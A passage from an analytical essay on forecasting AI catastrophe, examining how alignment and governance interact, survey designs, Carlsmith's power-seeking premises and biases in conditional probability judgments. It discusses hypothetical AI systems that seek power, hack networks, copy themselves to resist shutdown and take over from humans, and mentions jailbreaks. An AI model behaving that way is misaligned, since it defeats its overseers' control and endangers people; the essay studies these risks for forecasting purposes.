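| AI causes mass deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | AI systems kill over a million people within a year without any human intending it, and experts judge that the world's response has cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10% |
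| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 2050 | The system cost at least $5 million and has, for example, hacked a computer network, taken over a bank account or tried to copy itself |

Each of the four events either happens or doesn't, which makes 16 scenarios. Seven superforecasters estimated how likely each scenario was and how likely extinction would be in that scenario. Extinction here means that AI reduces the human population to under 5,000 before 2100. The scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping, so each person's scenario probabilities had to add up to 100%. The form showed the overall extinction risk that their answers implied.

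The group's overall risk estimate was 0.94%. The estimate rose to 10.7 times that, or about 10%, if all four events occurred, and fell to 0.3 times that, or about 0.3%, if none did. So as a group, these skeptics don't think the risk stays tiny whatever happens. But one answer of 70% and six near zero would also average 10%, so the figure doesn't show that most of the seven would be alarmed.

McCaslin and colleagues also collapsed the sixteen scenarios into a two-by-two table by keeping only the pathogens and the mass deaths.

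| Average risk of extinction | Mass deaths, ineffectual response | No such event |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens feasible | 6.21% | *x* |
| Pathogens not feasible | *y* | about 0.47% |

The text of their report does not give values for *x* and *y*, so the interaction contrast, 6.21 − *x* − *y* + 0.47, cannot be calculated from it.

The superforecasters gave a 2.82% probability to both events happening, which contributes 2.82% × 6.21%, or 0.18 points, to the overall 0.94%. In an earlier survey, the group had put the chance of feasible pathogens at 39% and the chance of the mass deaths at 6%. If those figures still held, about 36% of futures would have only the pathogens, 3% only the mass deaths, and 58% neither. The futures with neither would contribute about 0.27 points, leaving 0.49 points for the futures with only one of the events. If neither event ever lowers the risk, the contrast must then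 be between slightly below zero and about +5 points.

The contrast's position in that range depends mostly on *y*, the risk when AI has killed a million people, the world has responded badly, and nobody can cheaply make an extinction-level pathogen. If *y* is about 6%, the pathogens add nothing to the risk and the contrast is close to zero. If *y* is about 0.5%, most of the risk comes from the two events occurring together, and preventing either would remove most of it.

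### How close the events come to alignment and governance

The mass-deaths event is the closest of the four, but it combines both factors in one question. AI systems killing a million people against everyone's intentions is an alignment failure, and an ineffectual global response is a governance failure. If the event doesn't happen, there may have been no mass deaths, or a strict and effective treaty may have followed them. A superforecaster who gives a low risk in that case might be relying on the engineers or on the governments. Separate questions about the deaths and the response would have come much closer to the table this subject needs.

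The other events are less closely related to alignment or governance. An attempt to shut down a power-seeking system involves both bad behaviour by the AI and a sensible reaction from its developers. AI systems that keep people from voting might be obeying a government that wants those people excluded. Whether a pathogen is feasible depends on biology and cost.

An accident can also change governance. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, was surprised that experts expected more risk after a warning event. Such an event suggests that AI is dangerous, he wrote, but it could also frighten governments and companies into taking the danger seriously. The institute replied that the concerned group in its 2023 study did expect to lower its estimate after a series of escalating accidents, mostly for that reason. The mass-deaths event avoids this ambiguity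 because its definition includes a failed response. A survey on alignment and governance would likewise have to specify the governance outcome in every combination, because a forecaster told only that alignment has failed may assume that regulators react.

The survey also can't show whether skeptics and concerned experts combine events differently, because McCaslin and colleagues gave it only to the skeptics. They considered the task too laborious to offer more widely. Its 16 scenarios require 32 estimates from each person. Asking about alignment and governance would take only four scenarios and eight estimates, so effort is a weaker reason for leaving them out.

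Two of the seven had changed their overall estimates since the earlier survey, in July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through the scenarios may have caused the changes. If it was the scenarios, some skeptics may give low estimates partly because they have never considered several failures at once. But there was half a year of AI news between the two surveys, and two people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

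### Multiplying the separate answers

Asking about each event separately and multiplying the results would be easier. This can be tried with data from the earlier survey, which gives a relative risk for each event, meaning a superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk if the event happens divided by the same person's overall estimate. The averages were 13.4 for exclusion from public life, 1.9 for the pathogens, 23.2 for the mass deaths and 2.4 for the attempted shutdown.

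13.4 × 1.9 × 23.2 × 2.4 ≈ 1,400

The group's average overall risk in that survey was 0.25%. Multiplying it by 1,400 gives a 350% chance of extinction.

Part of the problem is that the events overlap. Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk of extinction at 1%, and two warning signs always appear together, in 10% of futures. If she puts the risk in those futures at 8%, each sign has a relative risk of 8. Multiplying the two gives 64, but seeing both signs tells her no more than seeing one, so the correct figure is still 8. Relative risks can safely be multiplied if the events are independent both in general and among the futures that end in extinction, but warning signs of the same danger seldom are.

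Averaging over people causes a separate problem. For any one forecaster,

relative risk × probability of the event = share of her total risk that lies in futures with the event

and this share can't exceed 100%. But the superforecasters gave the exclusion event an average probability of 16% and an average relative risk of 13.4, which would put 214% of the risk in those futures.

The impossible figure comes from one unusual answer. One superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% probability but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, a relative risk of 100. The other seven gave the event an average probability of 18% and an average relative risk of about 1. Each forecaster's answers are coherent. The unusual forecaster's answers, for example, place half of the total risk in futures where the event happens (0.5% × 100). But the average relative risk, (100 + 7 × 1) / 8 ≈ 13.4,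 doesn't match any forecaster's answer.

### Two safeguards against an epidemic

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates under various assumptions about safeguards and about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

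| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, but two safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard requires developers to keep the most advanced AI models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Under the other, major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders.

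One safeguard resembles alignment because it makes AI systems behave as their developers want, and the other resembles governance because it is a law. The comparison is loose because a rule that models must be proprietary is also governance. The study is also about people misusing AI, and a model that reliably refuses to help a terrorist might still pursue dangerous goals of its own.

For the influenza scenario, two corners of a two-by-two table are available: 1.25% with neither safeguard and 0.4% with both. The institute's summary doesn't state the estimates for model safeguards alone (*m*) or screening alone (*s*) in its text, and the contrast depends on them:

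1.25 − *m* − *s* + 0.4 = 1.65 − *m* − *s*

If either safeguard alone brought the risk down to 0.4%, the contrast would be +0.85 points. If neither reduced the risk alone, it would be −0.85 points. If each divided the risk by the same factor whether or not the other was in place, each alone would leave a risk of about 0.7%, and the contrast would be about +0.24 points.

Model safeguards and DNA screening could plausibly be substitutes or complements. If an attacker needs both instructions and DNA, either a model that refuses to give him the instructions or a supplier that refuses his order can stop him, which suggests substitutes. But a model without safeguards might also teach him to disguise the order. Screening would then work better with safeguards in place, and the two could be complements.

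With both safeguards, the estimate is 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%. The difference of 0.1 points may understate the risk that AI still adds, because screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI and so push the risk from them below 0.3%.

Most participants in the study also clearly misjudged one of the weights. They thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but by April 2025 the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. An expert who had answered 0.3% overall and 1.5% given that capability should then have raised her overall estimate most of the way to 1.5%, without changing her mind about how dangerous the capability was. A skeptic whose low estimate depends on good governance could make the same mistake by overestimating the chance of good governance.

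### What group figures hide

Both studies report group figures, which can follow a rule that no one in the group accepts. This could happen if one forecaster gave the either-is-enough figures from the earlier table of rules and another gave the both-are-needed figures.

| Risk (invented) | Both inadequate | Only governance adequate | Only alignment adequate | Both adequate | Interaction contrast |
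|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | +20 points |
| Both are needed | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | −20 points |
| Average of the two | 35% | 25% | 25% | 15% | 0 |

In the averaged forecast, alignment and governance each reduce risk by 10 points whether or not the other is adequate, although neither forecaster believes this. A funder who has no idea which forecaster is right could still reasonably expect the first success in either area to reduce risk by 10 points. But a researcher who used the average to study how forecasters think would wrongly conclude that they see no interaction between the two.

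Averages also give more weight to people with high estimates, because their contrasts are usually larger. Suppose six skeptics each say 0.4%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.025%, which gives each a contrast of +0.225 points, and a seventh person says 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%. The average contrast is about −2.7 points, which indicates complements, although six of the seven people treat alignment and governance as substitutes. The superforecasters' survey could be distorted in this way. One of its seven respondents gave an overall estimate of 4.2%, while the other six can't have averaged much more than 0.2%.

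The biological study reports medians, which limit the influence of extreme answers but can get the sign wrong even when everyone agrees on it.

| Risk (invented) | Both inadequate | Only governance adequate | Only alignment adequate | Both adequate | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who trusts engineers | 20% | 20% | 2% | 0% | −2 points |
| Forecaster who trusts regulators | 20% | 2% | 20% | 0% | −2 points |
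| Forecaster who trusts both a little | 4% | 3% | 3% | 0% | −2 points |
| Median of each column | 20% | 3% | 3% | 0% | +14 points |

All three forecasters treat alignment and governance as mild complements, but the medians make them look like strong substitutes because the median in each column can come from a different person. The forecaster who trusts engineers thinks governance alone is useless, and the one who trusts regulators thinks alignment alone is useless. In each case the other two forecasters disagree, so the medians don't reflect either view.

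In the sixteen-scenario survey, McCaslin and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the scenarios and the risks within them separately, then combined the two sets of averages. This can produce an overall risk higher than any forecaster's own estimate. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 40% chance and puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% whether or not it happens. Another gives the event a 2% chance and puts the risk at 10% if it happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. Their overall estimates are 0.1% and about 0.3%. Averaging the probabilities and risks separately gives the event a 21% chance and a risk of about 5% if it happens. The overall risk is then about 1.1%, nearly four times the higher of their own estimates, because the event's likelihood comes mostly from the first forecaster, who thinks it harmless, and its danger from the second, who thinks it very unlikely.

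The survey's 0.94% seems to contain some of this effect. The eight superforecasters in the July 2023 survey averaged 0.25%, for a total of 2 points. The two later increases, of 0.3 and 3.2 points, bring the total to 5.5. The average for the seven who took part is therefore about 0.8%, or less if the eighth person's original estimate was above zero.

Researchers can avoid all these distortions by calculating the contrast for each person before summarizing the group. McCaslin and colleagues released their survey data, so anyone can do this for their four events and count how many of the seven superforecasters have positive and negative contrasts. A survey on alignment and governance should report the same counts for skeptics and concerned experts, and compare each person's contrast with their estimate of overall risk.

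## Forecasts broken into steps and individual breakdowns

Some forecasters have published the intermediate probabilities behind their overall estimates, occasionally with written reasons. These probabilities show at which step each forecaster expects the danger from AI to be averted. Most date from 2021 to 2023 and may not reflect the forecasters' current views.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks one route to catastrophe into six premises about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as engineering or military strategy. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole route.

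Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, who answered alone in September 2022 and then discussed their answers as a team. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives the group's final medians, from May 2023.

| By 2070, given the earlier premises | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
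| Such systems are feasible and affordable | 65% | 80% | Slow technical progress |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | Weak demand, or heavy penalties |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 58% | Alignment proves easy |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Alignment succeeds anyway, or developers hold back |
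| Nearly all humans permanently lose power to AI systems | 40% | 5% | Governments respond, ordinary defences hold, or a takeover is too hard |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | The AI systems create a good future |
| All six (product) | 5% | 0.2% | |

An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces how good the future could be. It can include futures in which nobody dies but humans have permanently lost control, so these figures aren't comparable with the estimates of extinction or collapse in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. The table shows Carlsmith's original figures, but by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

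The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises combined, which multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. They thought it twice as likely that people would have strong reasons to build such systems and find it hard to make them safe. They were more optimistic only about what would happen after that, with the last three premises multiplying to 0.5% for them and 25% for him, a fiftyfold difference.

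Faster AI progress alone would therefore do little to close the gap. If the superforecasters became certain of the first two premises and changed nothing else, the product of their probabilities would rise from 0.2% to 0.3%.

Part of the difference between Carlsmith and the superforecasters comes from values. Carlsmith considers the last premise largely a question of philosophy and ethics, since someone could expect AI systems to take over and still think they might create a good future. Without that premise, the probabilities for the steps after alignment proves hard multiply to about 1.3% for the superforecasters and 26% for Carlsmith, still a twentyfold difference.

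### Good governance or a difficult takeover

The superforecasters may have given low figures for the later steps because they trust society to catch misaligned systems in time. But they could equally think that a takeover would be very hard even if society responded badly.

In discussing the fifth premise, Carlsmith writes that whether a system succeeds in seizing power depends on its capability and on the opposition it meets. Some of that opposition is governance, such as product recalls, new regulations and international agreements. The rest consists of obstacles that anyone trying to seize power would face, such as secure networks, rival AI systems, chip factories that cost billions of dollars to build, and infrastructure that still needs human workers.

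The two readings match the two kinds of skeptic described earlier. Only a figure that depends on good governance would rise if governance were certain to be inadequate.

The fourth premise has a similar problem. Fewer systems will do a trillion dollars of damage if researchers solve a hard alignment problem or if a regulator keeps unsafe systems off the market. The argument also covers only systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. It leaves out catastrophes caused by adequately aligned systems, so even a full explanation of all six numbers would leave half of the two-by-two table blank.

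### Reasons behind the numbers

Forecasters' written reasons can help separate faith in governance from doubts about takeover. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects responses from readers, mostly researchers, with their probabilities and main objections. Two of them gave low overall estimates for very different reasons.

An anonymous software engineer gave the fourth premise only 10% because early warnings, and people's reactions to them, would probably prevent such large failures. If the failures happened anyway, the engineer put the chance that humanity would lose power at 90%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the fourth premise 30% but the fifth only 0.5%, because he doubted that any loss of power would be permanent.

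The engineer relies on adequate governance, and so resembles skeptics who think either alignment or governance alone is enough. Thorstad is closer to skeptics who think neither is needed. These two readers show that both kinds of skeptic exist, but not which is more common.

Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, gave the fourth premise 90% and the fifth 95%, partly because he expected society to respond badly. He was pessimistic about whether governance would be adequate, but we can't infer from this how much he thought adequate governance would help.

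A forecaster's reasons for a single estimate can also mix governance with other protections. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave the fifth premise 20% and put the overall risk at 0.5%. He expected AI systems to keep one another in check, as rival states and companies do, and specialised AI systems to defend computer networks. He also thought governments could intercept chip shipments or destroy a rogue system's data centres, and that a frightening incident might lead to a moratorium while researchers worked on alignment. The first two protections could work without government action, while the others are governance. His 20% doesn't show how much he relied on each.

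In his replies, Carlsmith argued that competition between AI systems might not help humans, much as competition between humans hasn't given chimpanzees any power. He also thought few incidents would both be frightening enough to stop a profitable industry worldwide and come from a system too weak to take over. In his view, humanity's other advantages would mostly give people more time, unless researchers learned to align the systems or countries coordinated more than he thought likely. He and Aschenbrenner therefore disagreed mainly about how safe humanity would be without alignment, which is the part of the table where this argument can be informative.

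A forecaster can assign the fifth premise a very high probability and still have confidence in governance. *Will there be warning shots?*, a more recent source from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that humanity will essentially have lost once a rogue superintelligence exists, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system and might not lead people to act against superintelligence. Lawfare reports that the book compares a conflict with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Someone who believes this would put the fifth premise near 100% for a superintelligence, but could still expect a treaty like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose to remove most of the risk.

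### Steps that don't multiply to the total

The superforecasters also estimated the probability of all six premises together. Their median was 1%, five times the product of their separate medians. If that 1% and their medians for the first three premises are right, the last three together have a probability of 2.4% instead of 0.5%, which differs from Carlsmith's figure by a factor of about ten. The difference still arises in the premises that come after alignment has proved hard, but its exact size deserves little weight.

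The product of the median estimates for each step can differ from the median overall estimate, because forecasters can disagree about which steps are likely. For example, one forecaster might give an argument's two steps 5% and 90%, a second 90% and 5%, and a third 5% and 5%. The median for each step is 5%, and the product of those medians is 0.25%. But the forecasters' overall estimates are 4.5%, 4.5% and 0.25%, which have a median of 4.5%.

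The superforecasters' first answers varied similarly. Six of the 21 put the chance of the trillion-dollar failures at 5% or less, and nine put the chance of the loss of human power at 5% or less, but only four did both. One gave 2% for the failures and 50% for the loss of power, and another gave 60% and 1%. The group's low medians for the later steps therefore combine answers from forecasters who were optimistic about different steps.

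Between September 2022 and May 2023, the product of the separate medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. Other superforecasters had joined by the later date, which may explain part of the change.

Some individuals' answers didn't fit together either. One superforecaster's six probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but the same person put the overall risk at 15%. (Whether arguments with many stages push people towards low estimates is a separate question.)

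Over a longer horizon, the same group gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. This forecast covers another 130 years and a differently defined technology, so it doesn't contradict the 1%. But it suggests that some of these forecasters were less confident of lasting safety than of safety until 2070.

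In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland makes a related criticism of the premises. Lifland thought they could make estimates too low by directing attention to avoiding catastrophe instead of reaching a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. For example, a reader who pictures engineers shutting down one dangerous system may feel that the danger has passed, although the next system could be harder to stop. Lifland's own estimate for the six premises was 30%.

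### Research that nobody applies

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) comes closer to asking whether technical work is enough. Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first was how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical safety research. The second was how likely that outcome is because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

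To explain "enough", Bensinger suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years before AGI arrives, with nothing else changed. The median answers were 20% for too little research and 30% for systems not doing what was intended. The means were about 30% and 40%.

If the first risk is part of the second, the difference between them is the risk from misaligned systems that would remain even after all that research. Of the 43 people who gave single figures, 29 gave a higher answer to the second question than to the first, and 12 of those gave one at least twice as high.

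Several respondents explained their answers. One, who answered 10% and 12%, wrote that researchers might solve the technical problems but the people building AGI might not follow their advice. Another, at 26% and 66%, thought developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, those who spent resources on alignment might lose out to competitors, or alignment might be impossible. A third, at 20% and 90%, called enough technical research "necessary but not sufficient".

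These comments treat research and governance as complements. But alignment remains inadequate if developers ignore the research, so the comments don't show how much governance would reduce the risk once the most capable systems were aligned.

Respondents also understood the questions differently. One included failures to apply research in the first answer, which would shrink the difference. Another argued that a civilization willing to pause for such a large research project would probably also give up some of AI's competitive benefits, and that this willingness could remove most of the risk. That respondent was therefore imagining research accompanied by considerable governance.

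People who were more worried may have had less faith in research alone. Of the 26 people who answered 25% or higher to the second question, ten gave an answer at least twice as high as their first. Of the 17 with lower answers, only two did. But sorting people by their second answer creates part of this pattern, because anyone whose second answer is much higher than their first is more likely to land in the worried group. The survey went only to people who worked on AI risk, including staff at MIRI, where Bensinger worked, so it can't show how skeptics would have answered.

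### What one forecaster's successes leave out

Lifland's 2022 forecast divides the ways of surviving more finely than Carlsmith's premises do. He gave 10% to alignment being easy, 20% to technical work succeeding with little help from governance, 20% to technical work succeeding with very strong help from governance, and about 50% to catastrophe.

Each of these is a joint probability, the chance of several things happening together. The last 20%, for instance, is the chance that governance helps strongly, technical work succeeds and humanity avoids catastrophe. To get the chance of avoiding catastrophe given strong governance, he would also have to say how likely it is that governance is strong and catastrophe happens anyway.

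For each cell of the two-by-two table,

risk in the cell = P(catastrophe and the cell) / [P(catastrophe and the cell) + P(survival and the cell)]

Lifland's figures partly fill in the survival part. We could place the 20% of futures with strong help from governance in the cell where both alignment and governance are adequate, and the other 30% in the cell where only alignment is. Even this is a guess, because the 10% of easy futures could include some with good governance. Lifland didn't say how to divide the 50% of futures that end in catastrophe among the four cells, so here are two invented ways to do it.

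| | Survival | Catastrophe, version 1 | Risk, version 1 | Catastrophe, version 2 | Risk, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both adequate | 20% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Only alignment adequate | 30% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Only governance adequate | 0% | 10% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Both inadequate | 0% | 40% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

In version 1, the outcome depends only on alignment, so the interaction contrast is 100 − 100 − 0 + 0 = 0. Governance can matter only by making alignment more likely. In version 2, aligned systems are still dangerous, and more dangerous without good governance. The contrast is 100 − 100 − 40 + 20 = −20 points, so alignment and governance are complements.

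Neither version makes alignment and governance substitutes, because Lifland's list includes no futures in which governance saves humanity without alignment. If he had moved even a few percentage points of survival to futures in which a treaty keeps dangerous systems switched off, the contrast could have been positive. He may have thought such futures too unlikely to mention, or left them out to keep a forum comment short.

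Greenblatt's 2025 estimates and Lifland's 2026 estimates, described earlier, are conditional on governance, unlike the 2022 breakdown, but they don't include how often alignment would fail under each policy. Lifland's 28% risk of misaligned takeover under an international slowdown could mean that alignment fails in 28% of slowdown futures and always leads to takeover, or that it fails in 56% of them and governments contain the misaligned systems half the time. In the first case, the slowdown prevents takeovers only by giving researchers time to align the systems. In the second, it also prevents some takeovers after alignment fails.

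## How far conditional forecasts can be trusted here

A forecast of risk conditional on adequate governance describes the futures in which governance turns out to be adequate. It can be a poor guide to how much a funder would reduce the risk by making governance adequate, because governments don't tighten their rules at random. For example, they may do so after a frightening AI accident, and futures with such accidents tend to be dangerous.

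Suppose a forecaster imagines 1,000 futures, 200 of which contain such an accident. Governments usually respond well after an accident and seldom do otherwise.

| Invented figures | Governance adequate | Governance inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 futures with an accident | 24 catastrophes in 160 futures (15%) | 12 in 40 (30%) |
| 800 futures without one | 2 in 80 (2.5%) | 36 in 720 (5%) |
| All 1,000 futures | 26 in 240 (10.8%) | 48 in 760 (6.3%) |

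Adequate governance halves the risk whether or not there has been an accident. But the bottom row shows a higher risk with adequate governance than without it, because two thirds of the futures with adequate governance have had an accident, compared with about one in twenty of the others. If someone made governance adequate in all 1,000 futures, 50 would end in catastrophe (15% of 200 plus 2.5% of 800), compared with 100 if it were inadequate in all of them. Adequate governance therefore lowers the risk from 10% to 5%, even though the conditional forecasts are 10.8% with it and 6.3% without it.

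In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight writes that markets in conditional forecasts have the same problems as observational studies. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a critique of a proposal to choose policies by betting on their results, gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels of it die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* constructs a case, set around the 2016 American election, in which a society that relies on conditional markets makes the wrong choice.

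Conditional forecasts can also overstate how much governance reduces risk. If governments act well mainly in futures where people are generally competent, the risk given adequate governance may be low partly because those futures also have better engineers.

Asking about all four cells doesn't remove the problem and can reverse the sign of the interaction contrast. Suppose alignment is inadequate in the 1,000 futures above, and that where alignment is adequate, these accidents don't happen and governance lowers the risk from 4% to 2%.

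contrast from the true effects: 10 − 5 − 4 + 2 = +3 points

contrast from the conditional forecasts: 6.3 − 10.8 − 4 + 2 = −6.5 points

This forecaster believes that alignment and governance are substitutes, but her honest conditional forecasts make them look like complements.

The wording of a question can show respondents which kind of answer to give. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson) distinguishes suppositions in the indicative ("if governance is adequate") from those in the subjunctive ("if governance were adequate"). If everyone in the street is carrying an umbrella, it is probably raining, but if someone were to hand everyone an umbrella, the weather would stay the same. A busy respondent could easily miss a change from "is" to "were", so a survey should also state why governance improved.

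### Adding, averaging and multiplying

A forecaster may also have clear beliefs about alignment and governance but combine them badly. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, asked students to imagine a whisky production line with four steps, each with a known, independent chance of error. Some students estimated the chance of at least one error in the product, and others the chance of none. Another group solved mathematically identical problems about virus strains in the blood.

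If the error rates are 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, the chance of at least one error is 7.8%. Adding the rates gives 8%, which is nearly right, but averaging them gives 2%. Most of the 40 students started with errors typical of averaging. The students then practised on 60 problems, seeing the correct answer after each one. A model that adds or averages the stated figures fitted better than a multiplying model for 78% of the students before practice and 42% after it. Many of those who estimated the chance of at least one error became accurate by learning to add. The only students who seemed to multiply were some of those who estimated the chance of an error-free bottle.

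Adding the effects of separate conditions hides interactions between them. A forecaster who starts from a general level of worry and subtracts a fixed amount for each piece of good news will produce an interaction contrast of zero, even if she would say on reflection that either alignment or governance alone is enough.

A table with two factors may be simple enough to avoid the worst of this. Juslin and colleagues' second experiment included problems in which only one or two steps could go wrong, and students showed some grasp of how the risks interact before receiving any feedback. People also seem able to keep a threshold in mind while combining several pieces of information. In *Information integration in multiple-cue judgments*, Slovic and Brehmer tested whether the strain of combining information leads people to treat curved relationships as straight lines, and three experiments didn't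 support the idea.

The form of the answer can help too. *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats* (Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues, 2011) used problems about medical tests. In a typical problem of this kind, 2% of people have a disease, and the test is positive for 96% of them and for 8% of everyone else. Someone who tests positive has about a 20% chance of having the disease, but people usually give a much higher figure. With odds, the calculation takes one multiplication. The odds of disease start at 2 to 98, and a positive result is 12 times as likely with the disease as without it (96 / 8), so the new odds are 24 to 98. With logarithms of the odds, the multiplication becomes an addition.

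Thirty students solved 18 problems in each format without pen and paper. Half received only an explanation of the scale, and the others also learned the rule for combining the numbers.

| Answers exactly right | Probabilities | Odds | Logarithms of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale explained | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| Scale and rule explained | 3% | 53% | 85% |

Part of the advantage over probabilities comes from having two numbers to combine instead of three. The researchers also warn that better answers need not mean deeper understanding. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) recommend another remedy, which is to state problems as counts. For example, of 1,000 people, 20 have the disease, and 19 of them test positive. Of the 980 healthy people, 78 also test positive, so 19 of the 97 positive results are correct. The table of accidents above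 uses counts for the same reason.

Mandel (2014) points out that most psychological research since the 1970s on reasoning with conditional probabilities has used problems that give people the numbers they need. A forecaster has to estimate for herself the probability that a misaligned AI escapes a competent regulator, and her difficulty in doing so may matter much more than her arithmetic.

### Longer descriptions get higher probabilities

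Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Their experiments supported the prediction that "unpacking" an event, by listing ways it could happen, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. "An AI catastrophe" should therefore get a lower probability than "an AI catastrophe through engineered disease, war between states, or sabotage of food supplies", even from someone who meant it to include all of these.

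Professional experience doesn't stop people from judging a hypothesis more likely when it is split into parts. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff at large international accounting firms judged how likely events concerning a client were. Splitting one hypothesis into four that together meant the same thing more than doubled its judged likelihood.

A survey's wording could create an apparent interaction between alignment and governance. If the survey lists five routes to disaster for the case where both fail, but only one for each of the other cases, respondents will tend to raise their estimates for the double failure. This will make alignment and governance look more like substitutes than respondents believe they are. Shortening the description of the double failure would have the opposite effect.

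Superforecasters may make fewer of these mistakes. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave them laboratory tests of coherence (whether their answers obey the rules of probability and logic), consistency and discrimination. The superforecasters matched or beat less accurate forecasters and undergraduates with no forecasting experience, but they could still make the same errors less often. The experiments on adding and averaging used only students, and nobody appears to have repeated them with superforecasters judging remote risks.

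### The multiple-stage objection

In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects to estimates that multiply the probabilities of many steps. He thinks people find it hard to change their view of the world enough when they only suppose that the earlier steps have happened. His main example is the journalist Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his existing view of Trump, rather than the view he would hold after watching Trump win the earlier ones.

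Learning that one safeguard has failed may require a large change in the forecast for another. Suppose there is an 80% chance that society is competent. If it is, two safeguards each fail independently 5% of the time. If it is not, they each fail independently 80% of the time. The first safeguard then has a 20% chance of failing (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80%). If it fails, society is probably incompetent, and the chance that the second also fails rises from 20% to 65%. A forecaster who raises it only to 30% will put the chance of both failing at 6%, although her own beliefs imply 13%.

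Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have read about overconfidence may avoid high probabilities. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of the nomination, which required roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. A forecaster who refuses to assign probabilities that high can make almost any outcome look improbable by splitting it into enough steps.

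The best experimental support for the objection comes from *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012). In three experiments, supposing that something was true changed people's other beliefs less than learning that it was true did. If people followed the standard theory, both would change those beliefs equally.

Conditional forecasts are likely to be least accurate in whichever cell of the two-by-two table the forecaster finds most surprising. A skeptic who expects alignment and governance to go well may raise her risk estimate too little when she supposes that both have failed. If she believes that success in either is enough, and her true estimates are 20% if both fail and 0.1% in every other cell, then saying 2% for the double failure shrinks her contrast from 19.9 points to 1.9. A concerned expert may find a double success just as hard to imagine. If he believes that both are needed,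 and his true estimates are 10% if both succeed and 30% in every other cell, then saying 20% for the double success shrinks his contrast from −20 points to −10. In both cases, the forecaster's view about the interaction would look weaker than it is.

Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that breaking an estimate into steps makes people think each one through and counters their tendency to plan too optimistically. Companies routinely estimate what share of potential customers will complete a purchase by estimating each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. But a company can often measure the rate at each step among customers who actually reached it, so those rates are already conditional on the earlier steps. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such data and must estimate the conditional probabilities by judgment.

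*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which listing separate routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability. Someone who lists ten mutually exclusive routes to extinction, and feels that 1% is as low as she can reasonably go for each, reaches 10% even if each route deserves 0.1%. People who argue that survival requires many things to go right can make this error when they list everything that could go wrong.

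*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports that Good Judgment's survey described the multiple-stage objection to reviewers and asked whether multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gave a figure significantly different from a direct estimate, and in which direction. A two-by-two survey should include a similar check by asking for the overall risk directly and comparing it with the weighted average of the cells.

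### When every cell is below 1%

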